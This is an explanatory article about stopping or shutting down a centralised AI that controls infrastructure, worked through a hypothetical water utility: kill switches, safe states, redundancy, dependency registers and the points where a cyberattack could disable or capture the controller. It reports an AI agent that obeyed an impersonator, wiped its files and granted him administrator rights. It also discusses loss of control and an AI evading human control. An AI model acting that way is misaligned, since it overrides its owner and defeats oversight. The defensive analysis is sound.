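# Shutting Down or Destroying a Centralised AI That Controls Infrastructure

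## What a centralised AI controller is, and four ways it can stop

A centralised AI controller is a single AI system that controls the equipment of a whole infrastructure, with no independent second controller in normal use. The infrastructure could be a city's water supply, a regional power grid or a network of traffic signals. Ordinary automation has run such equipment for decades, mostly through many small controllers that each operate one pumping station or one junction. A single AI controlling all of them can coordinate better, for example by slowing a pump in the east of a city because a tank in the west is nearly full. However, one failure, or one order to stop, then affects every pump at once.

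Such an AI acts through operational technology (OT), the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. OT includes industrial controls, building management systems and fire control systems, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries.

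### The control loop

In a hypothetical water utility serving one million people, one AI in one data centre sets every pump and valve. Treated water in storage lasts 12 hours, and a pressure surge can burst a main within 90 seconds.

The loop starts with a pressure gauge on a water main. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer at the pumping station, sends the gauge's reading over the utility's network to the data centre. The AI there combines it with thousands of other readings, forecasts how much water the city will draw, and computes a setting for each pump and valve. Software turns the settings into commands and sends them back over the network to the local controllers, which change a motor's speed, turn a valve or open a breaker (the switch that cuts a motor's electricity). The gauge then measures the new pressure in the main, and the loop repeats.

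Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, separates the AI model from the program that runs it. The model's output has no effect until the program, which holds the passwords and permissions, executes it. The utility's staff could break this control loop at any link. For example, they could leave the model running but withdraw the program's permission to send commands to the pumps.

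Loops like this can be fairly slow. According to the trade site Cooling Post, Google's data-centre cooling system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It then picks the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and a local control system checks the choice before acting on it. At that pace an AI could miss a 90-second surge entirely, so something faster has to protect the main, however good the AI is. A safety instrumented system does this with separate sensors, logic and valves or breakers that bring a process to a safe state whatever the main controller does.

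### Advising, acting within limits, running the loop alone

The AI's authority varies widely depending on the step between its output and the pump, even when the loop looks the same on a diagram.

An advisory AI recommends a setting, and a person decides whether to use it. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind started with this kind of system in 2016. It recommended cooling settings for staff to carry out. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is now funding tools that support power-grid operators in real time.

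By August 2018 Google's AI was controlling the cooling directly, which put it on the next level, action within limits. Operators supervised it and could take over if an action looked too risky, according to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in trials on two commercial buildings. The AI chose setpoints, the target values that ordinary controllers then hold, and the building's previous controller took over whenever no safe action remained. According to the survey, the constraints hold if the AI's prediction model is right. A limit that separate equipment enforces does not depend on that model, so when judging a design it is worth asking which kind of limit it has.

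An AI that runs the control loop alone needs nobody's approval, and no other controller limits its commands. A person may still be able to override it, but otherwise it runs continuously. Perez places such systems at the upper end of a scale of autonomy and thinks they are the hardest to stop.

The same model can operate at any of these levels. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for AI control of liquid cooling in data centres, describes how an operator might move a model from one level to the next. The operator first tests the AI in simulation and on a physical test rig. The AI then runs in "shadow mode", where it receives live sensor data and computes settings that the system logs but never applies. Next, it controls a non-critical part of the plant under supervision before the operator gives it broader autonomy.

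CISA's guidance clearly favours the lower levels. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. It says large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. It also calls for a way to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. For that to work, the operator needs a fallback, meaning a staffed and tested way to continue the service without the AI, perhaps at a reduced level. A centralised AI controller with full authority is close to the arrangement the guidance warns against, but the guidance is voluntary, so a utility could lawfully ignore it.

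### What AI controls in late 2026

A single AI that runs a whole infrastructure is still mostly a design idea, but AI already runs substantial parts of infrastructure, and those parts are growing.

The nearest parallel to the invented utility is a water treatment plant at Hwaseong in South Korea, owned by the state water company K-water. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes AI control of all eight treatment processes, from the inlet valves to ozone dosing, on a cycle of one to five minutes. To dose coagulant, the chemical that makes fine dirt clump and settle, the system sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity. It then predicts the dose with a model suited to conditions such as heavy rain or excessive algae, injects the chemical, and adjusts as new readings arrive. Another part of the system forecasts demand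 and chooses which pumps to run. Shin works for K-water, but the American Water Works Association, whose leaders toured the plant, also describes AI running the major processes.

The plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres of water a day, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. That is 260 litres each for a million people, which roughly matches the scale of the example. But 25 people still work there in shifts, and the AI controls only the treatment plant, not every pump and valve in a city's network. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* announced a plan to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, still lists the savings from those 43 plants as projected.

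K-water argues for autonomy because it is faster. Shin reports that an operator working from laboratory tests and reference tables needs more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality. Blue Dot Network praises the AI for removing the reliance on manual intervention in a crisis. This looks like a gain, but it also makes the AI harder to do without. Staff who no longer handle storms will be out of practice if the AI stops during one, and CISA lists this loss of manual skill among the risks.

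The largest recent case in electric power is in China. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI platform in July 2026 for its 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. The platform handles forecasting, dispatch (deciding how much each source generates), monitoring and market trading. A manager there says that forecasting river inflow and planning operations now takes about 10 minutes instead of one to two hours. It is unclear from the report whether human dispatchers approve the schedules, so the platform could belong to any of the levels above. According to the same report, analysts expect that a single AI framework will "eventually" connect power plants, grids, storage and users.

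AI control has its longest record in cooling, but even there it is not fully settled. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% from learned control in a working data centre. It also notes that critics faulted Google's famous 40% figure from 2016 for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says such control "remains in its early stages" in production-scale data centres. In ordinary buildings, *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed system that sets chilled-water valves every five minutes within built-in safety limits.

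Most utilities have not gone this far. New York's regulators opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026, and Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that they are worried about reliance on AI. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses, none of which involves operating valves. In South Korea, Busan Metropolitan City plans to have its waterworks operate autonomously and aims to complete the project by 2029.

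### Four ways the AI can stop

When the AI's screen goes blank, control room staff may not know at first which of four causes is responsible. They need to find out, because the cause largely determines how soon they can restart the AI.

Attackers may have disabled it. CISA warns that they can manipulate an AI's data, its models or the software that deploys it. Restarting the same software may then restart the trouble, so someone has to find the intrusion first. (Attackers may also capture the AI and leave it running, which can be worse.)

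A fire, flood or bomb could also destroy the controller, leaving nothing to restart until the invented utility finds other machines. The utility's data centre is a single point of failure, meaning that its loss stops the whole service unless a fallback is ready. A spare server in the same basement would not change that, since one flood would ruin both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that were supposed to fail independently.

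The operators may have ordered a shutdown, a deliberate stop that they can in principle reverse. They might do so for maintenance, because the outputs look wrong, or because they fear loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. Perez describes a large shutdown that did not involve infrastructure. On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models from all users, after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them and the company could not sort its users by nationality. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Chatbot users can wait nineteen days, but the invented utility's customers have only enough water for 12 hours.

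A kill switch is any mechanism, at any level, for quickly stopping an AI system from outside it. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* gathers several opinions on how hard one is to build. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of an "ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate and safely degrade a system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* adds that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. The utility's AI sits in one building, which makes it one of Vermeer's easy cases to stop, but dealing with what the pumps do afterwards is hard.

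The last possibility is self-termination, in which the system stops, erases or destroys itself when a preset condition is met. One form is the dead man's switch, which stops the system unless it keeps receiving a permission signal. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building one into every data-centre chip, so that the chip runs only if it receives a message every minute. A new signal may be enough to restart a system that has only stopped, but to restore an erased one, the operators need a clean copy stored elsewhere.

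The categories overlap in practice. For example, an intruder who blocks the permission signal causes the controller to terminate itself. Perez describes an AI agent that took orders from a man who had copied its owner's display name. Without further verification, the agent wiped its files, gave him administrator rights and switched itself off. It shut down by obeying an order, but the cause was an attack.

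A stopping mechanism can also fail in two ways. It can shut the system down when nothing is wrong, which is called a false trip, or it can fail to act in a real emergency. Engineers call the chance of the second failure the probability of failure on demand.

### A stopped AI is not yet a safe water supply

The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk AI system to "a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state. For infrastructure, it is a condition in which the physical process can remain without causing serious harm. Switching off the AI does not by itself put the process in that condition. Perez cites the process plant as the standard cautionary example, because an abrupt stop there can cause the release of dangerous material that it was meant to prevent.

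A long water main holds many tonnes of moving water, and an abrupt change in flow sends a pressure wave along the pipe. The pressure changes by roughly the density of water times the speed of the wave times the change in the water's speed. Water has a density of about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, so if the wave travels at 1,000 metres per second and the flow slows by 1 metre per second, the pressure changes by about one million pascals, or ten times atmospheric pressure. Cutting power to every pump at once can therefore burst a main. Slowing the pumps over several minutes avoids most of the surge.

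At the invented utility, the state of the AI, the state of the service and the safety of the process can come apart in several ways:

| What happens | Is the AI running? | Does water reach customers? | Is the process in a safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff take over the pumps after a planned handover | No | Yes | Yes |
| The AI halts and every pump holds its last speed | No | Yes, at first | No: demand shifts, and tanks overflow or drain |
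| The AI halts and every pump cuts out at once | No | From storage, if the mains survive | No: a surge may burst a main |
| The pumps slow gradually and the tanks supply the city | Yes or no | Yes, for up to 12 hours | Yes, for up to 12 hours |
| A faulty sensor leads the AI to close the outlet valves | Yes | No | No |

In an emergency, a designer would usually aim for the fourth row, but that state lasts only until the tanks are empty. Homes and hospitals then have no water, and fire crews have none to pump. The utility therefore has two deadlines. Whatever prevents the surge has to act within 90 seconds, without waiting for a person or the AI's next cycle. The people who restore pumping have 12 hours, minus the time they take to notice and understand what happened. The 12 hours also depend on how the AI ran the pumps beforehand. An AI that saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap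 will let the tanks run low for part of each day, unless the utility sets aside a reserve that the AI cannot use.

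## Deciding how much to entrust to one system

The hypothetical utility has 12 hours of stored water, which limits how long its AI can be out of action. Whether one AI should control every pump and valve is a separate question. Engineers could instead divide the network among several controllers, or leave parts of it to people. The usual argument for a single AI is that it can coordinate the whole network, the utility has only one system to secure and audit, and everyone knows where to switch it off.

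### What coordination is worth

Under conventional control, a pump holds a set pressure and each valve takes the flow it needs, but the pump and valves don't respond to each other. The pump has to supply enough pressure for the most demanding valve, and half-closed valves elsewhere waste much of it. *Comparing Approaches to Distributed Control of Fluid Systems based on Multi-Agent Systems* (Logan, Stürmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that treating the system as a whole can save up to 20% of operating energy.

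Coordination also changes who goes without in a shortage. *On PI-control in Capacity-Limited Networks* (2024) describes a simulated heating network that cannot meet demand. Without coordination, several buildings far from the plant fell below 5°C while those nearby stayed comfortable. With coordination, no building fell below 10°C, but none stayed comfortable. A water utility faces a similar choice when its pumps cannot keep up, and people should probably decide how to share the shortage before an AI does.

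However, controllers can coordinate without a central one. In distributed control, each pump or region has its own controller, which exchanges plans with its neighbours. Logan and colleagues compared three forms of it on a generic system of pumps and valves, and energy use came close to the optimum under central control. They also note that central control is not very popular in practice for such systems, because it requires collecting every measurement in one place and maintaining a model of the whole system.

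The performance lost by dividing control among several systems depends on where engineers draw the boundaries. Blizard and Stockar (2025), in *Optimality Loss Minimization in Distributed Control with Application to District Heating*, simulated a heating network in which each controller optimised its own objective, given its neighbours' plans, and revised its plan until all the plans were consistent. They then searched for the division whose overall performance came closest to that of a central controller. Their best division raised heat losses by 1.9%, while a baseline division of similar size raised them by 22%. *A Decentralized Optimal Feedback Flow Control Approach for Transport Networks* (2018) found a performance loss below 2% in a simulated transport network for 95 of 100 random weightings of the goals, although a smaller example lost 15% at one planning horizon.

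In *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?*, Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato (2021) showed mathematically that controllers which communicate only with their neighbours can even outperform central control if delays grow fast enough with the number of links. All of this evidence comes from simplified models, and Blizard and Stockar's network had only four heat users. Still, it suggests that a utility would lose little by dividing its network well. The need for coordination is a good reason not to isolate controllers from each other, but a much weaker reason to put a single AI in charge.

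### One system to secure, audit and switch off

With a single AI, the utility has one software version to test, one set of access rights to review and one log to read after an incident. This is a real advantage for a small utility with few specialists. But auditors can approve the AI without establishing whether the city could manage without it. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of AI in UK financial firms, Shelby (2026) points out that an accurate, documented and well-supervised system can still be a severe liability if the firm hasn't rehearsed how to continue after losing it.

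An attacker who breaks into the single AI also gains control of the whole network. Armed attackers could strike its building, as they have already struck cloud data centres. Dividing the city into four regions helps less than it seems if all four controllers run the same software and accept the same administrator's password, because an attacker who gets into one can use the same method on the others.

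The argument about location is sound but incomplete. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that anyone trying to stop a system with many points of failure has to find and disable each one. It also notes that engineers regard a single point of failure as a devastating flaw and build in copies to remove it. If the utility runs a live copy of its AI in a second data centre, staff have to stop both and make sure the copy does not take over automatically when they switch off the original.

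Loss of human skill is more an argument against automation in general than against centralisation. Four regional AIs would leave pump operators with as little practice as a single AI would. But with separate regional systems, staff can run one region by hand for a day without putting the whole city at risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the term "slow capture" for a gradual loss of control over years, as people come to depend on AI, lose competence and let oversight weaken. No alarm sounds during that time because nothing fails.

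### Why a second copy helps less than expected

Suppose a utility's AI controller is down 0.1% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the utility is without it for about 8.8 hours a year. If the utility adds a second controller that can do the whole job, is also down 0.1% of the time and fails independently, both are down together for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time, which is about 32 seconds a year.

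Two real controllers share things such as power, software, sensors and maintenance crews. Engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause and disable its partner as well. If q is the fraction of time that one controller is down, the pair's yearly downtime is roughly:

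(beta × q + ((1 − beta) × q)²) × 8,760 hours

With beta at 5%, shared failures cause 0.05 × 0.001 × 8,760 hours, or about 26 minutes, of downtime a year. Independent failures that happen to overlap add only 28 seconds. A third identical controller would reduce those 28 seconds to a few hundredths of a second but leave the 26 minutes unchanged. The utility would do better to spend the money on finding and removing shared causes of failure.

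Even 5% may be optimistic. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended values of 11–20%, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5–7% in the industry's data handbook. At the higher values, the pair would be out of service for 58 to 105 minutes a year. Those figures are for valves, detectors and gauges. Two copies of one AI program could do considerably worse, since the same unusual reading can cause both to make the same mistake.

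The 8.8 hours is also only an average. Many short outages adding up to that total would barely lower the invented utility's tanks, but one 14-hour outage would empty them. The model assumes that people repair shared failures as quickly as any others, which recent experience gives reason to doubt.

### Two outages that redundancy did not prevent

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. TechTarget reported disruption at airlines, healthcare organisations and government agencies.

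CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 input fields, when the software supplied only 20 values. Testers had put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never had to read the missing value. A rule in the July update required that value, so the software tried to read it from beyond the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

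CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This did not repair machines that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July, ten days after the update, for about 99% of the Windows installations to be back online. If a utility had run Falcon on two Windows controllers, it could have lost both that morning. The update did not affect Mac and Linux computers, or Windows machines that were switched off or disconnected during the 78 minutes. A spare controller would therefore have kept working if it had run a different operating system or received its updates a few days later. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines.

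The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, is closer to what a centralised controller might suffer. It began late on 19 October 2025 in the automation that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program, the Planner, writes plans for directing traffic to machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out those plans, each in a separate zone so that the work can continue if one zone fails.

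One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, but then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the newer plan with its own. The clean-up then deleted this older plan, which was now in use, leaving DynamoDB's main address record empty. None of the three Enactors could repair the record, so engineers had to do it. The redundancy was part of the cause, because a single Enactor could not have collided with another. The beta-factor model counts failures from causes that copies share, but leaves out failures that arise from having copies.

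DynamoDB was back in just under three hours, but the whole event lasted about fourteen and a half. When the database returned, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew contact with so many of them that its requests expired before it could finish. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and engineers eventually solved it by limiting new work and restarting machines selectively. Later, automatic health checks removed healthy equipment from service, in effect a false trip, until engineers turned off the automatic removal. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which used outside measurements, put the disruption at over 15 hours and named Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. The invented utility would have run out of water during an outage that long.

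Some separation did work, since customers with copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies, although updates lagged. InfoQ (2025) describes the debate that followed about redundancy, multi-region designs and leaving the public cloud. AWS also switched off the Planner and Enactor automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw, so its engineers could presumably manage the addresses some other way.

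### The cost of a stop and the will to order it

A utility that cannot do without its AI will hesitate to switch it off, even if the switch is easy to reach. Suppose a duty manager thinks there is a probability p that an intruder controls the AI. If an intruder does control it and it keeps running, the damage will be H. Stopping the AI prevents that damage but causes damage C of its own, whether or not there is an intruder. To minimise expected damage, the manager should stop the AI when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/H.

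Suppose H is $100 million. If a stop would leave the city without water, C might be $40 million, and the manager should wait until the suspicion reaches 40%. If staff can run the pumps themselves and a stop costs $1 million, a suspicion of just over 1% is enough. These figures are invented, and the model leaves out what the manager might learn by waiting. But it does show that a fallback affects the decision to stop as well as the recovery. A utility that copes well without its AI can stop it earlier, on weaker evidence, and tolerate more false trips. Full tanks have a similar effect, because a precautionary stop costs little if staff can restore pumping within 12 hours.

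Gruetzemacher applies similar reasoning to national emergencies, arguing that the threshold for a drastic measure should roughly match the damage the measure would do. Leaders who expect manageable harm from a shutdown are more likely to order one. Gruetzemacher argues that this would make the threat of a shutdown credible, and so might deter an AI system that was considering whether to evade human control. Unlike the point about leaders, the deterrence argument assumes an AI that plans around how people will respond, which makes it speculative. Gruetzemacher does not extend it to accidental loss of control.

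Gruetzemacher's framework puts measures confined to a single data centre in its mildest class, which involves no significant restriction of critical infrastructure. That classification would be wrong for the invented utility. The city depends on one data centre to run its water supply, so a measure confined to that centre would cause a citywide emergency.

Dependence also creates opposition to a shutdown. *Can't we just unplug it?* observes that people who would suffer from a shutdown have a reason to resist it, and asks who the "we" in its title is. The utility's manager, a hospital and the mayor may each give a different answer. The decision may also not be made locally. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, reports on the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan US bill that would require developers to slow, pause or switch off any AI system that threatened to cause a catastrophe.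 If the bill became law, a utility that rented its model from such a developer could lose it without having a say.

A water utility can more easily maintain supply and still be able to shut down its AI if it has backup ways to deliver water and keeps the AI in one place. Hand-operated pumping stations and tanks that feed the city by gravity make a shutdown less disruptive. Extra copies of the AI protect against some failures, but staff then have more to find and switch off.

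### Building a register of dependencies

A utility can find out how much it depends on AI by adapting the register that Shelby proposes for financial firms. It starts with a service, such as supplying tap water, and lists every AI component the service relies on, including AI inside purchased products, which staff may not know about. The utility then decides how long a disruption it can tolerate. For the water supply, the limit is 12 hours at most, and less when the tanks are low.

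A time limit alone won't catch an AI that keeps answering promptly while its answers get worse, which Shelby calls silent degradation. The utility should therefore also decide in advance what level of error counts as failure, for example tank levels below the reserve or demand forecasts that miss by more than 15% for three hours. AWS had a similar problem during its outage. Its support site could bypass an account-checking system that failed to respond, but the system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

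Next comes the test of substitutability, which asks what would happen to the service without the component. Shelby calls a component substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, within the tolerated disruption. If neither is possible, it is irreducible. Combining this with how critical the component is gives four tiers. For the invented utility, part of the register might look like this:

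| AI component | If the utility loses it | How the service continues | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump and valve control, after the utility has retired manual operation | Tanks empty within 12 hours | It does not | 1: critical, irreducible |
| The same control, with trained staff ready to take over | Pumping costs more | Staff run the pumps | 2: critical, degradable |
| Demand forecasting | Pumping no longer matches demand | Another forecasting model | 2: critical, substitutable |
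| Detection of pipe wear from sound recordings | Repairs are less well targeted | No other method uses the recordings | 3: less critical, irreducible |
| Customer chatbot | Telephone queues grow | Another supplier's chatbot | 4: less critical, substitutable |

Tier 1 is what Shelby calls the danger zone. The utility should either try to move a component out of it or have its board accept the risk openly. In Tier 2 it has to define and rehearse the fallback, and in Tier 3 it should watch for components that gradually become critical. Tier 4 needs only ordinary monitoring. The first two rows describe identical software, but an untested or unstaffed fallback does not count, so a budget cut in the control room could move the AI from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

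Shelby also advises assessing each provider across all the services that depend on it. A water utility could go further and add a column for shared causes of failure, listing the power feed, network, sensors and software supplier behind each row. Such links are easy to miss. During the AWS outage, customers worldwide lost one way of logging in to its Redshift data warehouse because the software looked up user groups in Northern Virginia.

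The tiers depend on judgement, as Shelby acknowledges, and the worked examples in *The AI Resilience Gap* are stylised. Two engineers could disagree about whether a component is critical. Discussing the disagreement would still be useful, especially if it showed that they had different ideas of what the night shift can do.

### Regional controllers, different models and local control

Several regional controllers would limit the damage from many faults and make a shutdown less disruptive. A manager who can switch off one quarter of the network will need less evidence to act than one who has to switch off all of it. But these benefits depend on the controllers being truly separate, each with its own power and access credentials. The utility should also update one region at a time, allowing several days for problems to appear, because a faulty update installed in every region overnight would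 again give the city a single point of failure.

Another option is to have a different AI model check the first, but with language models this check is less independent than it appears. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1–0.3 among people.

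Other results are more encouraging. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found that their correct answers overlapped only partly, with correlations of about 0.38–0.65, so a mixture of models could catch some mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well their responses compress together. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for this difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. Careful selection therefore helps somewhat, but having several suppliers does not show that their systems will fail independently.

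These experiments tested language models on answering questions, so their numbers may not carry over to models that control pumps. Two pump controllers could still fail in the same way for simpler reasons, such as learning from the same utility's records or reading the same broken gauge. A set of fixed rules would differ more from the AI than a second AI would. For example, a rule could start a pump when its tank is 60% full and stop it at 90%. Such rules would waste some electricity and would still need their own level sensor.

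The third alternative keeps one AI but puts local controllers beneath it. The AI chooses targets for the whole network. The controller at each pumping station works to those targets, rejects any outside its limits, and follows a stored schedule if the AI stops sending them. This keeps most of the coordination, and the AI stays in one known place. Logan and colleagues note that local control often preserves a minimum function during a malfunction. Similarly, at AWS, virtual servers that were already running kept working while customers could not launch new ones.

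However, an AI could keep every pump within its local limits and still drain the city's tanks by morning, because no single station's readings would look abnormal. The tanks therefore need low-level alarms that do not pass through the AI.

The best starting point for the invented utility seems to be local controllers beneath one AI, with fixed rules stored at each station and updates introduced one region at a time. If pump control is still in Tier 1 of the register, the utility should reduce the AI's authority until the staff on duty could take over everything it still controls before the tanks run out.

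## Finding where a cyberattack could disable or capture the controller

Local controllers with stored schedules would protect the hypothetical utility against many accidents. Attackers could still get around them, for example by stealing an operator's password or reprogramming the controllers. The utility therefore has to check the whole control loop for points where someone could interfere, which security engineers collectively call the attack surface.

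### Four outcomes of an attack

An attacker could silence the AI, deceive it, take it over, or make it shut down when it should not. Control room operators have to respond differently to each.

Silencing the AI means stopping it from working or keeping its commands from reaching the equipment. The equipment then has to run on its own, as thousands of wind turbines did in 2022. On 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. The turbine maker Enercon used the service to monitor and control 5,800 turbines totalling 11 gigawatts. Enercon said the turbines kept generating in automatic mode, Evwind reported. Germany's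 cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability because the network operators had other ways to communicate, according to Power Technology.

Viasat stabilised its network within days but had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems. Many wind farms had no backup link, according to Modern Power Systems, so Enercon replaced hardware or moved sites to mobile networks. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reported that Enercon had reconnected just over 95% of the affected turbines by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack. A pumping station that loses contact with its AI may also have to manage for weeks, so its stored schedule has to work for more than one ordinary day.

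Attackers had a similar effect on at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025. They damaged the devices that connect each site to the grid operator, but the farms kept generating, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team. They also tried to erase data at a plant that heats almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them. A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. That is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's finding that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

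A deceived AI keeps working normally, but on false information. Restarting it does not help, because it will read the same false information again. Staff have to find instruments they trust and run the pumps themselves until they know which readings are wrong. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland did not need deception, because they could command the equipment directly.

In a takeover, the attacker gives orders with the authority of the AI or an operator, and staff first have to cut off those orders. On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies within 30 minutes, and about 225,000 customers lost power. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* relies on staff interviews because the US team could not independently review the technical evidence. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC,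 the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, concludes that the attackers caused the outages by using the companies' own control software. Their malware only helped them get in and slowed the recovery. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, but the companies were still operating under constraints two months later.

Several people operated the breakers in that attack, whereas at the hypothetical utility one intruder could operate every pump by giving the AI a false goal.

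Attackers struck Ukraine again on 17 December 2016, at a single transmission substation. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university teaching notes, puts the loss at about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of Kyiv's consumption, for one hour. Two security companies later analysed malware that could send commands to breakers automatically. The teaching notes treat its use in the attack as established, but E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated this as only "possibly true" because the grid company had not confirmed finding the malware.

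The last outcome is a malicious shutdown. On the same day as the other Polish attacks, attackers stopped the steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. They switched the industrial controllers to stop mode and locked them with new passwords, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Staff reset the controllers to factory settings and restored their programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity, although the attackers remained in the network for more than two hours after the recovery began.

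The plant's staff first thought a contractor had made a mistake, and they reported the stop for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. Resetting the controllers had shortened the outage but erased their logs, which made this harder. A utility that continuously copies its logs to a separate machine can reset its controllers without losing those records.

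Control room staff may also be unsure which outcome they face. If the stations can follow their stored schedules, withdrawing the AI's permission to send commands is a sensible first step in every case. It stops a captured or deceived AI from doing more harm, and makes little difference if the AI has already stopped sending commands. Staff can take this step before anyone identifies the attacker. The Record reports that formal attribution of the main Polish attacks to Russia's Federal Security Service came only in July 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) notes that two security companies had earlier pointed to a different group.

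### False readings, poisoned training data and hidden instructions

An AI that controls a water system can monitor it only through sensors. If an attacker makes a draining tank look full, the AI may send less water to it, and its commands will look sensible to anyone who sees the same reading.

Physics provides a check. The water level in a tank changes each hour by:

(inflow − outflow) ÷ area of the tank

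If 1,000 cubic metres an hour flow into a tank with an area of 2,000 square metres and 600 flow out, the level should rise by 20 centimetres an hour. If the gauge shows no change, either one of the three instruments is wrong or the tank is leaking. Software should also add up small discrepancies over time, because an alarm that sounds only at 5 centimetres an hour would miss an error of 4 centimetres an hour, which grows to almost a metre in a day.

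An attacker who controls the link that carries all three readings could falsify them and make them agree, so at least one gauge needs its own route to the control room. CISA also suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, which can mean sending someone to look at the tank.

More sophisticated attackers could use adversarial inputs, which are data altered slightly to make a model produce a wrong answer. Staff may see nothing odd in the readings. Fixed limits at each pumping station would still reduce the damage.

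Monitoring software can look for unusual behaviour, but CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems they expect. Suppose the software checks the AI every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. The utility would get about 105 false alarms a year and perhaps no real attacks. If every alarm stopped the AI, it would stop needlessly about twice a week. It would be better if each alarm prompted a check against a second instrument, and staff stopped the AI if that check failed too.

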